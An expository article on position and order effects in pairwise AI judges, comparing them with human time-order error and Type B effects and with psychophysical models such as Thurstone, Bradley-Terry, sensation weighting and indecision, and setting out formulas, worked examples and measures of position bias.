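# Order effects in pairwise AI judges and what psychophysics says about correcting them

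## How pairwise judgments are made and modeled

An AI judge is a language model that reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. AI judges cost far less than human raters, so developers use them to compare chatbots, label training data and guide the training of new models. However, an AI judge often picks a different winner when the same two responses swap places. A comparison has an order effect when its result depends on which item comes first. The most familiar order effect in AI judges is position bias, a tendency to favor the first or the second response regardless of its content.

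People show order effects too. Psychophysicists, who measure how judgments depend on stimuli, have studied one of them since 1860, when Gustav Fechner described the time-order error, a systematic over- or underestimation of the first of two successive stimuli relative to the second. Psychologists have since developed ways to measure and correct for such effects. Whether their methods help with AI judges depends partly on how similar order effects are in people and AI judges, and partly on what "correct" means. To answer either question, we need a model of what a comparison is.

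### What an AI judge receives and returns

The judge's input is a prompt that contains the user's request, two candidate responses and an instruction naming the quality to compare, such as coherence. Because a prompt is a string of text, one response has to occupy the first slot and the other the second, even when the task has no natural order.

The judge can give a verdict (first, second or, in some set-ups, a tie), or the evaluator can read the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. In *Who can we trust?*, a study of how to pool several AI judges, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish "hard" models, which they fit to verdicts, from "soft" models, which they fit to probabilities. Using only verdicts loses information, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as one win. Swapping the order of the two options can also change the probability a lot without changing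 the winner.

Ranking is the most visible use of pairwise judgments. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) mentions ranking chatbot responses, scoring variants of a model, filtering generated candidates and triaging documents. Pairwise judgments can also be applied to items other than responses, such as exam questions, which *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) places on a scale of difficulty. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of items. Five hundred questions make 124,750 pairs, and twice that many comparisons if each pair appears in both orders, so evaluators often run only a sample of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the rest.

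AI judges also label preference data. The judge marks the better response in each of many thousands of pairs, which then become training examples, often for a reward model. A reward model is a learned function that gives a response a single score meant to reflect human preferences or some other measure of quality. A language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. In other set-ups, the judge supplies the reward directly during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from the judgments of AI models instead of humans. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, report that RLAIF greatly reduces annotation costs and list position bias among its weaknesses.

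### Latent scores and the difference model

A pile of verdicts is not yet a ranking. A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. The usual way to get from one to the other is to assume that every item has a latent score, an unobserved number for its quality, and that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(i beats j) = F(s_i − s_j)

Here s_i and s_j are the latent scores, and F is a function of their difference that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Under this model, called the difference model, an item with a score of 3 beats an item with a score of 2 as often as an item with a score of 10 beats one with a score of 9.

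One standard choice of F comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone started from the fact that the same observer gives different answers when comparing the same two things on different occasions. He concluded that the perceived value of a thing fluctuates, and he constructed the scale so that the fluctuations around each score follow a normal curve. On any one occasion, the item with the higher momentary value wins. Thurstone meant the law to apply to gray values and lifted weights, but also to handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Judging handwriting and drawings is closest to an AI judge's work, because no instrument measures the excellence of handwriting or of an essay.

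In the simplest version, Case V, the fluctuations are independent and have the same spread for every item. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) still uses this version, with each item's quality as a normal variable centered on its true score. The difference between two such variables has a spread √2, or about 1.41, times as large. If two responses' scores differ by one unit, where a unit is the spread of a single item, the gap is 1/√2, or about 0.71, standard deviations of the difference. Under the normal curve, the higher-scoring response then has a 76% probability of being preferred.

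Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the main alternative in 1952. Their model uses the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a gap of 1 into 73%. The two figures are compatible because the models use different units. Stretching the logistic scale by a factor of about 1.2 brings the curves within one percentage point of each other everywhere.

The Bradley-Terry version is useful mainly because it is linear on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability of its not happening, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. *Paired comparisons with ties* writes the log-odds that one item beats another as the first item's score minus the second's. A gap of 1 between the scores gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and each further unit multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring item an 88% chance of winning and a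 gap of 3 gives it 95%. Any other fixed advantage for one side, such as a better position in the order, adds a fixed amount to its log-odds.

Fitting such a model improves results only modestly over counting wins. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that an earlier comparison by Liusie and colleagues found almost identical results from the two methods when every pair was available, and small but consistent gains for Bradley-Terry when only some were. The model is also useful for studying order effects because it specifies what a verdict would look like if order did not matter.

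### The psychometric curve, sensitivity and criterion

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the physical difference between two stimuli and can vary it. For example, one tone might always last 500 milliseconds while the other lasts between 400 and 600. As the varying tone gets longer, the listener judges it the longer of the two more often, and this proportion follows an S-shaped curve called the psychometric curve. The curve has the same role as F, with a physical quantity on the horizontal axis.

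Two numbers describe most of the listener's pattern of choices. The point of subjective equality is the stimulus difference at which the listener chooses each item half the time. The difference limen is the difference needed for a set level of correct discrimination, often 75%, and experimenters commonly measure it from the point of subjective equality. If the listener above chooses each tone half the time when the varied tone lasts 515 milliseconds, and calls the varied tone longer 75% of the time when it lasts 545, the point of subjective equality is 15 milliseconds from true equality and the difference limen is 30 milliseconds. *Context Memory Discrimination and Recognition in Humans* takes the same approach with pictures that range from a living room to an office. It fits a logistic curve to each participant's answers, then measures bias by the 50% point and sensitivity by the width of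 the curve between 5% and 95%.

Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates the two items, and it determines how steep the curve is. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before giving a particular answer. An observer who needs stronger evidence to answer "second" than to answer "first" has a biased criterion, which shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its steepness. Thurstone's law doesn't allow for such a bias, because it assumes that every positive difference in perceived value yields the answer "A" and every negative one yields "B". Thurstone doubted this only for very small differences, and thought the assumption "probably of minor importance".

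*Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* points out that forced choice, in which the observer must name one of two intervals, deserves its reputation for measuring sensitivity alone under classical theory only if the observer has no bias toward either interval. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* shows that with a neutral criterion, a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct in each interval, as in Thurstone's Case V and for the same reason. With a biased criterion, the two intervals have different psychometric curves, and performance in the favored one looks better than the observer's sensitivity warrants. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* calls this problem position bias, the same name used for AI judges, and notes that others call it interval bias.

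A formula in *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026) keeps these quantities apart. With i in the first slot and j in the second, it reads

P(i beats j) = ℓ/2 + (1 − ℓ) · F[γ + d(s_i − s_j)]

The lapse rate ℓ is the proportion of trials on which the judge chooses between the two responses at random. The discrimination d measures sensitivity, and doubling it halves the difference limen. The order or response bias γ moves the point of subjective equality to a gap of −γ/d. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a γ of this kind to the Bradley-Terry formula for AI judges. The cause of a nonzero γ can't be identified from its value alone. A response's position may have changed how good it seems to the judge, or only how readily the judge answers "first", and the curve shifts by the same amount in both cases.

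AI judges pose a further difficulty because the quality of an essay, unlike the length of a tone, has no physical scale. The analyst has to estimate the scores from the same verdicts that the scores are supposed to explain. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* proves that multiplying every score by a number and dividing d by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. One judge's verdicts therefore cannot show whether the responses lie far apart or the judge is highly sensitive. Qian and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a single judge; when several judges compare the same items, the judges' relative sensitivities can be measured.

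### The balance condition

The plain difference model implies that

P(i beats j) + P(j beats i) = 1

*Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019), a paper on choices between lotteries, calls this condition the balance axiom. In a single comparison, the two probabilities must add up to 1 because one of the items has to win. But an evaluator of AI judges usually gets them from two different prompts, one with i first and one with j first, and they need not add up to 1. Imposing the condition means assuming that order does not matter. It also implies that an item compared with a copy of itself wins exactly half the time, the case tested in the laboratory with two equal stimuli.

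Take responses A and B, where A is better by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and suppose that the first slot is worth 1.5.

| Presentation | Log-odds that A wins | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 1.0 | 73% |
| A first, B second | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| B first, A second | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

Each response now usually wins when it comes first, A with probability 0.924 and B with probability 0.622. The two probabilities sum to about 1.55.

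Swapping the responses changes the likelier winner here because the first slot's advantage is larger than the gap in quality. Had that advantage been only 0.5, A would have been the likelier winner in both orders, but the two probabilities would still have summed to 1.20. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the responses changes the winner, so it can be zero even for a judge that fails the balance condition on every pair. It also depends on the test set, since the same slot advantage flips close pairs but not lopsided ones. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, cites earlier evidence that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The difference model predicts some variation with difficulty even when the bias is constant.

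### Removed, cancelled and hidden

Writers on AI judges often use words like "debias" and "eliminate". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, recommends judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts disagree, which it claims "eliminates systematic position bias but doubles cost". Such a claim could mean several things, which are useful for different purposes.

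A correction has removed an order effect when none of it remains in any pair's estimate. For the pair in the table, averaging the log-odds from the two orders, 2.5 and −0.5, gives the true gap of 1.0. This works because, in this example, being first gives either response the same advantage. If being first were worth 1.5 to A but only 0.5 to B, the log-odds would be 2.5 and 0.5, and their average of 1.5 would still include an order effect of 0.5.

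Counterbalancing, which means presenting items equally often in each order, cancels an order effect in the total but not in individual verdicts. Suppose two chatbots are equally good and the first slot is again worth 1.5, so that whichever response comes first wins 82% of the time. Over 200 different questions, with each chatbot first on half of them, each can expect 82 wins from the first slot and 18 from the second. The total of 100 each is right, which is enough for a leaderboard. But the same 200 verdicts are poor preference data, because each is a training example and most simply record which response came first.

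Cancellation also happens in human data. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* reports an average bias of −0.03 between the two sides of a screen, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The mean is near zero because left and right biases offset each other. The study's conclusions held up when the model allowed for bias, but the small mean alone did not guarantee this.

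An order effect is hidden when it still influences the results but the usual check no longer shows it. The tie rule hides order effects by turning every reversal into a tie, so someone who inspects only the final labels finds no reversals. But even if A is better than B by a full unit, the rule records A and B as equal when the two verdicts disagree. With a weaker slot advantage, A would have won outright more often. The order effect therefore still helps to decide which pairs end up as ties.

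Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can hide an order effect in a way that is harder to detect. Qian and colleagues average the probability that an item wins from the first slot with the probability that it wins from the second, and the result satisfies the balance condition by construction. For A the average is 65%, where a judge with no order effect would give 73%. Averaging removes either slot's advantage, but it also shrinks the apparent gap in log-odds from 1 to 0.62, and checking the averaged probabilities for balance would not reveal this.

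*The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* gives a human example of opposite biases that cancel in the average and are hidden by it. The bias between two intervals was 0.03 over all trials, which is close to zero, but it ranged from −0.19 to 0.25 when trials were split by what had happened on the previous trial. Participants leaned toward the interval they had just chosen after a correct answer, and toward the other one after a mistake.

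## Time-order error in human comparisons

Fechner discovered the time-order error by having people lift pairs of weights, one after the other. Even when the weights were equal, the first tended to feel lighter than the second. The error is positive when observers overestimate the first stimulus and negative when they underestimate it, so the lifted weights showed a negative error.

The size of the error is the difference between the point of subjective equality and the fixed stimulus. For the listener in the earlier example, a varied tone of 515 milliseconds seems as long as a fixed tone of 500. If the fixed tone came first, the second tone needed 15 extra milliseconds to match it, so the time-order error is +15 milliseconds. If the fixed tone came second, the error is −15 milliseconds. From here on, the fixed stimulus is called the standard and the varied one the comparison.

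The sign of the time-order error can change with the stimuli. Mikulan, Bruzzone and colleagues (2017), in *Time-order-errors and duration ranges in the Episodic Temporal Generalization task*, asked 20 listeners whether two successive tones lasted equally long. The error averaged +5.7% of the standard with standards of 300 to 500 milliseconds, and −13.8% with standards of 1,200 to 2,000 milliseconds. In a further experiment, they spaced the comparison tones by equal ratios instead of equal steps. The point of subjective equality lay above the standard in both orders, by 24% when the standard came first and by 29% when it came second. A pure time-order error would have moved it in opposite directions in the two orders, so most of the shift had to do with the choice of comparison tones. Testing only one order could not have separated this effect from a time-order error.

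Psychologists have long disagreed about whether time-order error arises in perception or in answering. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) recounts that many psychophysicists of the mid-twentieth century attributed it to faulty method or a bias in judgment. Two studies from the 1970s tested for such a bias by changing the question. Sometimes people judged whether the second stimulus was greater or less than the first, and sometimes the reverse. Someone with a habit of answering "greater" would favor a different position under each wording, but the error hardly changed. This is evidence against a habit tied to particular words, but it doesn't rule out a habit of favoring one position when in doubt, which wouldn't depend on the wording.

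### The Type B effect

The time-order error shifts the psychometric curve sideways. Order can also change the curve's steepness, which is called the Type B effect. By convention, this effect is the difference limen when the standard comes first minus the difference limen when the comparison comes first. If a listener's limens are 50 and 70 milliseconds respectively, the Type B effect is −20 milliseconds. A negative value means that people discriminate better when the standard comes first.

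Lillie Martin and Georg Müller noticed this effect with lifted weights in 1899, but few researchers studied it over roughly the next century. One reason is that experimenters usually pool the two orders, which hides the effect and can distort the difference limen.

The difference model cannot explain a Type B effect. Even if the memory of the first stimulus fades, so that the first slot adds more noise than the second, the total noise in the difference is the same whether the standard or the comparison comes first. The slope of the curve is therefore the same too. A biased criterion doesn't change the slope either, because it only shifts the curves sideways.

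A 2024 meta-analysis shows that the effect is common. It covers experiments in which people saw or heard a standard and a comparison one after the other and chose the larger, and researchers measured their difference limens separately for each order. Twenty of the papers studied duration and six studied other attributes, such as brightness and line length. The reviewers expressed each effect as a standardized mean difference, which is the gap between the two difference limens divided by the spread of limens among participants.

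| Experiments | Mean effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, all | −0.61 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Duration, standards longer than 500 ms | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.48 |
| Duration, standards shorter than 500 ms | −0.23 | −0.51 to 0.05 |
| Other attributes | −0.86 | −1.07 to −0.65 |

These effects are substantial, except for brief durations, where the interval includes zero. Because the effect has many names, the reviewers searched by following citations instead of using keywords, which can miss papers. Most papers also left out the correlation between the two limens, which the calculation needs. The reviewers assumed 0.75 and reached the same conclusions with 0.5 and 0.3. The estimate for attributes other than duration is based on only a handful of experiments.

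### Sensation weighting

Åke Hellström, a psychologist at Stockholm University, developed the sensation weighting model from a loudness experiment published in 1979. According to the model, people don't compare two stimuli as such. They blend each one with a reference level, a sense of how large such stimuli usually are, and then compare the two blends. Apart from a scale factor, the perceived difference d is

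d = [w₁x₁ + (1 − w₁)r₁] − [w₂x₂ + (1 − w₂)r₂] + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the sensations produced by the first and second stimuli, r₁ and r₂ are the reference levels, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the stimuli, and b is any bias in judgment. A positive d means the first stimulus seems larger. When both weights equal 1, the reference levels drop out and the formula becomes the ordinary difference model with a bias.

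Suppose two tones both last 1,000 milliseconds, the reference level is 900 for both slots, the weights are 0.5 for the first tone and 0.7 for the second, and there is no bias. The first blend is 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 900 = 950, and the second is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 900 = 970. The first tone therefore seems 20 milliseconds shorter than the second, which is a negative time-order error. If both tones last 800 milliseconds instead, the blends are 850 and 830, and the first tone seems longer.

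The reversal is easier to see in the general formula for two equal stimuli of size x with one shared reference level r:

d = (w₁ − w₂)(x − r) + b

When the second stimulus has the greater weight, people underestimate the first relative to the second in pairs above the reference level and overestimate it in pairs below. This happens because the perceived magnitude of the stimulus with the smaller weight shifts more toward the reference level.

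The same weights produce the Type B effect. In the example, lengthening the second tone by 100 milliseconds changes the perceived difference by 70 milliseconds, while lengthening the first by the same amount changes it by 50. If the listener needs a perceived difference of 35 milliseconds to answer correctly 75% of the time, the difference limen is 35/0.7 = 50 milliseconds when the comparison comes second and 35/0.5 = 70 milliseconds when it comes first. In general, the limen is inversely proportional to the weight of the comparison's slot.

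Hellström argues that listeners combine their memory of a stimulus with knowledge of what such stimuli are generally like. Memory is noisy, so the combination is more useful than the memory alone. On this view, the time-order error is a side effect of an otherwise sensible way to compare things.

Hellström and colleagues tested the model on judgments of duration. In their first experiment, 61 participants compared bursts of white noise. In the second, 50 compared silent intervals that began and ended with a flash of light. The standard lasted 100, 215, 464 or 1,000 milliseconds, in separate blocks, and 900 milliseconds passed between the two stimuli. After each answer, the computer moved the comparison's duration one step closer to the standard's if the participant was right and three steps further away if the participant was wrong, which keeps accuracy near 75%.

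In a third experiment, with 65 new participants and the same flashes, Hellström and colleagues mixed two standards at random within each block, either 100 with 215 milliseconds or 464 with 1,000, so that participants could no longer anticipate the length of the first interval. The researchers reasoned that the reference level for the first slot would therefore settle between the two standards, at about 147 milliseconds for the shorter pair, and that the reference level for the second slot would shift somewhat toward the interval that had just ended. The time-order error should then rise for the shorter standard in each block and fall for the longer one. The table gives the ratio of the weights in the first two experiments, estimated by fitting the model, and the change in time-order error from the second experiment to the third.

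| Standard | w₁/w₂, noise | w₁/w₂, flashes | Predicted change in time-order error | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.02 | 1.15 | +11.0% | +5.2% |
| 215 ms | 0.99 | 1.16 | −3.4% | −4.8% |
| 464 ms | 0.96 | 0.91 | +15.9% | +6.0% |
| 1,000 ms | 0.79 | 0.60 | −12.6% | −8.7% |

All four changes went in the predicted direction, although three were smaller than predicted. This is good evidence that reference levels matter, because each comparison used the same kind of stimuli as before and only the other stimuli in the block had changed.

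The evidence on the weight ratios is less settled. At 1,000 milliseconds the second stimulus clearly had more weight, and the Type B effect was negative and statistically significant for both noise and flashes. Ratios above 1 at brief durations would mean that the first stimulus had more weight and that the Type B effect was positive. In the first two experiments, ordinary tests on the difference limens showed no significant positive effect, and Hellström and colleagues found support for one only in a further analysis of differences between participants. In the third experiment, however, the positive effect at 100 milliseconds was large and significant. The fitted model explained only 13% of the variance in individual results for noise and 15% for flashes, so the ratios are rough estimates.

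### The internal reference

The internal reference model blends only the first stimulus and leaves the second intact. Bausenhart, Dyjas and Ulrich (2015), in *Effects of stimulus order on discrimination sensitivity for short and long durations*, describe an observer who carries a running average from trial to trial. On trial n, the observer updates this internal reference with the first stimulus, X, and then compares the second stimulus with the result:

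Iₙ = g · Iₙ₋₁ + (1 − g) · Xₙ

The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much earlier pairs influence the current comparison. When g = 0, the observer uses only the present pair, as in the difference model.

Suppose g is 0.3 and the reference from earlier trials is 500 milliseconds. If a 600-millisecond comparison comes first, the new reference is 0.3 × 500 + 0.7 × 600 = 570. The observer compares this with the 500-millisecond standard and registers a difference of 70 milliseconds instead of 100. If the standard comes first, the reference stays at 500 and the observer registers the full 100. The comparison has less influence in the first slot, so the difference limen is smaller when the standard comes first. This is a negative Type B effect, and it occurs for any g above 0. A positive effect is impossible because averaging with earlier trials can only reduce the first stimulus's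 influence.

Mathematically, this is the sensation weighting model with w₂ fixed at 1, plus a rule for how the reference level changes over time, which yields additional predictions. If the comparison always comes first and was short on the previous trial, the reference is low, so the present comparison seems shorter than it is and has to be longer to match the standard. If the standard always comes first, this carry-over should not occur, because every trial adds the same value to the average. Bausenhart and colleagues' group in Tübingen had found this pattern in earlier experiments with 500-millisecond standards. Participants with a larger Type B effect also showed more carry-over, with a correlation of 0.89 for sounds but only 0.30 for visual stimuli.

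In its original form, the internal reference model predicts no time-order error when every trial uses the same standard, because the reference stays close to that standard. Adding a bias term lets the model produce the error without altering the Type B effect, but the term describes the error more than it explains it. The model does better with mixed standards, because the running average lies between the two standards, so the first stimulus is overestimated in short pairs and underestimated in long ones. Hellström and colleagues present the zigzag in their third experiment as support for sensation weighting, but the internal reference model also implies a zigzag. The two models can be distinguished by whether positive Type B effects exist.

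### The interval between the stimuli

Bausenhart and colleagues looked for such effects with brief stimuli in quick succession, the conditions under which earlier work had reported them. Their first experiment separated the stimuli by 1,000 milliseconds and used standards of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Twenty-four participants heard two bursts of white noise per trial, with nine comparison lengths and 20 trials for each length in each order. The average difference limen was 56 milliseconds when the standard came first and 85 when the comparison came first. As a share of the standard, the limens were 12% and 16%, and the Type B effect was about equally large for both standards. Order had no significant effect on the point of subjective equality.

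In the second experiment, another 24 participants compared sounds with only the 100-millisecond standard, with either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds between the two sounds. The negative Type B effect appeared again at 1,000 milliseconds, but at 300 it disappeared without reversing. Bausenhart and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to update the reference, and that at the shorter interval the second sound arrives before they have finished.

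The time-order error, by contrast, appeared at both intervals, with participants overestimating the first sound more at 300 milliseconds, where the Type B effect had disappeared. This is hard to explain if both effects come from the same unequal weights. When the two sounds have equal weights and equal reference levels, only the bias term b in the sensation weighting formula can produce a time-order error. The model can still fit the result with a larger bias or with different reference levels for the two slots, but the weights no longer explain the error.

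Bausenhart and colleagues also fitted both models to their data. For the sensation weighting model they used a version in which the two weights add up to 1 and the noisier slot gets less of it:

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise in the first and second slots. With the 100-millisecond standard of the first experiment, the fitted noise was 17.4 milliseconds in the first slot and 14.5 in the second, which gives weights of 0.41 and 0.59 and a ratio of 0.69. Fitting the internal reference model to the same averaged data gave g = 0.304, so the first stimulus kept 0.70 of its influence. In both models, the limen with the standard first is about 70% of the limen with the comparison first, and the two fit equally well. Psychometric curves alone can't show whether the listener's memory of the first sound had faded or whether earlier trials had mixed into it.

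The two research groups disagree about the results as well as the theory. For 100-millisecond noise bursts about a second apart, Bausenhart and colleagues found a clear negative Type B effect, but Hellström and colleagues found none. Among other differences in procedure, only the participants in Tübingen were told after every trial which sound had been longer. Bausenhart and colleagues also object that an earlier study by Hellström and Thomas Rammsayer measured the upper and lower limits of the difference limen in separate blocks, so a shift of the whole curve between blocks would change the estimated limen even if sensitivity stayed the same. The 2020 experiments separated the limits in the same way, so the objection applies to them too. The negative Type B effect is well established for durations of half a second or more, but the positive one for brief stimuli still needs confirmation by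 other laboratories and methods.

A longer gap between stimuli can reduce the time-order error, but not equally in both orders. In *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions*, Sierra, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2022) had participants compare visual intervals with a 120-millisecond standard. One group always saw the standard first, and another always saw it second. With the standard first, participants overestimated the first interval by 7 milliseconds when the gap was 400 milliseconds, and underestimated it by 4 milliseconds when the gap was 2,000 milliseconds. With the standard second, they overestimated the first interval by 25 milliseconds at the short gap and 15 milliseconds at the long one. The internal reference model, with its average near the standard, doesn't predict this overestimation. Sierra and colleagues reproduced the main trends by simulating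 an observer whose expectations change after both stimuli, not only after the first.

### Undecided observers

Rocío Alcalá-Quintana and Miguel García-Pérez give response bias a larger part in the time-order error. *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination* (2011) attributes the error to several factors that contaminate a single comparison process. The first stimulus may temporarily reduce the observer's sensitivity, the intervals between stimuli or between trials may be too short, and the observer may favor one response. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana later developed the last point into what they call the indecision model.

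The model starts from the noisy difference between two sensations, with no reference level and both slots treated the same. If the difference is clearly positive or negative, the observer answers accordingly. If it falls in a middle zone, the observer can't tell which stimulus is larger but has to guess, because a forced-choice task has no "undecided" option. People may not split their guesses evenly between the two answers.

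Suppose the stimuli are equal and the observer is undecided on 30% of trials. On the other 70%, noise favors each stimulus equally often, so each gets 35%. If the observer guesses "first" on 80% of the undecided trials, the first stimulus gains 24 percentage points and wins 59% of the time. With normally distributed noise, this moves the point of subjective equality by about a third of a difference limen, even though the observer's perception is unbiased. When the stimuli are very different, the observer is rarely undecided, so guessing has little effect.

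In this basic form, the model produces a time-order error but no Type B effect. Swapping the standard and the comparison mirrors the psychometric curve without changing its width. García-Pérez has proposed an extended version. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana have also argued that a reported Type B effect came from the analysis, which fitted the wrong kind of curve and did not allow for lapses of attention. The 2024 meta-analysts reply that the effect appears across decades of studies with very different methods of analysis, so a single mistake is an unlikely cause.

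The evidence for uneven guessing is better for differences between people. Hellström and colleagues split the variation among participants in their noise-burst experiment into components. The component they identified with judgment bias accounted for 24% of the variance, and the one they identified with the reference level accounted for 10%. They accept that guessing habits probably explain much of the bias, and they estimate that participants leaned toward "first interval longer" by an average of 3% to 4% of the standard. But a steady habit of guessing "first" can't explain why mixing the standards in the same block raised the time-order error for one and lowered it for the other. For that, participants would have to guess differently for short and long intervals.

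The three explanations are compatible, since an observer can blend a fading memory with past experience and also guess unevenly when in doubt. They cover different results:

| Result | Sensation weighting | Internal reference | Undecided observers, basic form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-order error with one fixed standard | Yes, from unequal weights or bias | Only with an added bias term | Yes |
| Error that changes sign between short and long pairs in a mixed block | Yes | Yes | Only if guessing habits change with length |
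| Negative Type B effect | Yes, if the second weight is greater | Yes | No |
| Positive Type B effect | Yes, if the first weight is greater | No | No |
| Carry-over from the previous trial | Not without a rule for updating the reference level | Yes | No |

Sensation weighting accounts for the most findings, but partly because its weights allow a Type B effect of either sign. Bausenhart and colleagues point out that this is a less risky prediction than ruling out a positive effect, so a negative effect is weaker evidence for the more flexible model.

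### Order effects in preference

People also show order effects when they choose what they like. Liking has no physical scale, so researchers ask people to rate each item on its own. The rating, called valence, runs from strong dislike to strong liking and replaces duration in the models.

In 1967 the psychologist Soon Koh reported that listeners tended to prefer the second of two pleasant musical excerpts but the first of two unpleasant ones. The sensation weighting formula gives this pattern when the second item has more weight, because the extra weight helps that item when both excerpts are above the reference level, as pleasant ones are, and hurts it when both are below. In *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, Hellström found a greater weight for the second item with successive color patterns and with jingles. Participants also preferred the second item on average, which Hellström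 explains by a reference level below the average stimulus. Later experiments with about 80 participants each found the unequal weights again, but no significant average preference for either position.

Written choices can show the opposite pattern. Mats Englund and Hellström found that people tend to prefer the item they read first in attractive pairs, such as apple and pear, and the item they read last in unattractive pairs, such as headache and stomach ache. The first item therefore seemed to have more weight. This could have been because it was always on the left of the page, or because of how the answers were worded. "Apple I like more than pear", for example, makes apple the subject of the comparison and pear the thing it is compared with.

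Englund and Hellström (2013), in *Beware how you compare*, separated these possibilities with 24 pairs of everyday items. In the first experiment, 168 participants saw the items side by side and chose among statements with arrows pointing to the preferred item, so the wording made neither item the subject. The effect disappeared, and the left and right items had nearly equal weights of 0.756 and 0.761. In the second experiment, 174 participants saw one item above the other, with the original sentences between them. The upper item, which was the subject of the sentence, had a weight of 0.72 and the lower one had 0.65, so the effect returned.

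One explanation is that people pay more attention to the subject of a comparison. A related theory, called feature matching, holds that they ignore what the two items share and check whether the other item has the subject's distinctive features, so attractive distinctive features count in the subject's favor and unattractive ones count against it. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but they show that position on the page was not enough to produce the effect. With a difference in weights of 0.07, moving from a pair rated −2 to a pair rated +2 changes the order effect by about 0.28 points on a preference scale that runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

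The pattern is small, but it matters when choosing a statistical model. A constant order term, like the γ in the previous section, gives one slot the same advantage in every pair. Englund and Hellström note that such a term can account for a positive or a negative order effect, but not for one that changes sign between liked and disliked items. They recommend using both orders and averaging to get an unbiased measure of preference. They also warn that a single participant who judges both orders may remember the first answer and repeat it to appear consistent.

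Some human preferences follow a different pattern. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people who saw two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. Participants still leaned toward the first option in a test where the options were criminals. If being first merely exaggerated how good or bad an option seems, they should have avoided the first criminal. For these choices, a constant advantage for the first slot fits better than unequal weights.

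## Order effects measured in AI judges

Tests of AI judges are usually simpler than the experiments on tones and weights. Researchers show the judge each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and count how often the verdict changes. But there are several ways to count, and the same judge can look unbiased on one measure and badly biased on another.

### Measures of position bias

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and has to name a winner each time. It picks the same response both times on 60 pairs, whichever response comes first on 30, and whichever comes second on 10. Position consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same, is 60%, and the reversal rate is the remaining 40%. The first-slot choice rate is the share of all 200 verdicts that go to the response shown first. Each of the 60 stable pairs gives one such verdict and each of the 30 first-slot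 pairs gives two, for a total of 120, so this rate is also 60%.

A second judge might also reverse on 40 pairs but favor the first slot on 20 of them and the second slot on the other 20. It would choose the first slot exactly 50% of the time, the same as a judge that never reverses. The reversal rate shows that order affects the judge's choices but not which slot it favors, so researchers often report both kinds of measure. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes two that Shi and colleagues proposed: position consistency, and "preference fairness", the extent to which a judge favors responses in one position.

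When ties are allowed, a judge can also name a winner in one order and call a tie in the other. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that twelve AI judges chose the first slot in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders on 4.2%. They kept their verdict on only 64.8%. The remaining 16% presumably combine a winner with a tie. Those verdicts also changed with the order, but a count of full reversals would leave them out.

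A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to order. If a judge picks A 90% of the time in either order, the reversal rate between two runs will be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, even though order has no effect. To separate the two causes, researchers have to repeat comparisons without swapping the responses.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first response gives the same answer every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges, both in production use, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 but position bias scores above 0.10, a level Norman and colleagues call severe.

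None of these counts measures how far the order moves a judgment. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) estimates this from verdicts on a five-point scale, from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the first slot. A candidate response starts in slot A and then moves to slot B, and the two verdicts are

v₁ = q + b  and  v₂ = −q + b

Here q is the preference for the candidate and b is the preference for slot A. Half the difference between the verdicts gives q, and half their sum gives b. If the judge answers +2 and then 0, both q and b equal 1.

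The method treats the steps of the scale as equal, and it fails near the ends. If q is 2 and the slot bias b is 1, the first verdict should be +3, but the scale stops at +2. The second verdict is −1, so the formulas give q = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which is half the true slot bias. With 500 candidates per judge, *The Format is the Filter* found a small bias toward the second slot in a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and a bias toward the first slot that dominated a Nemotron model's verdicts.

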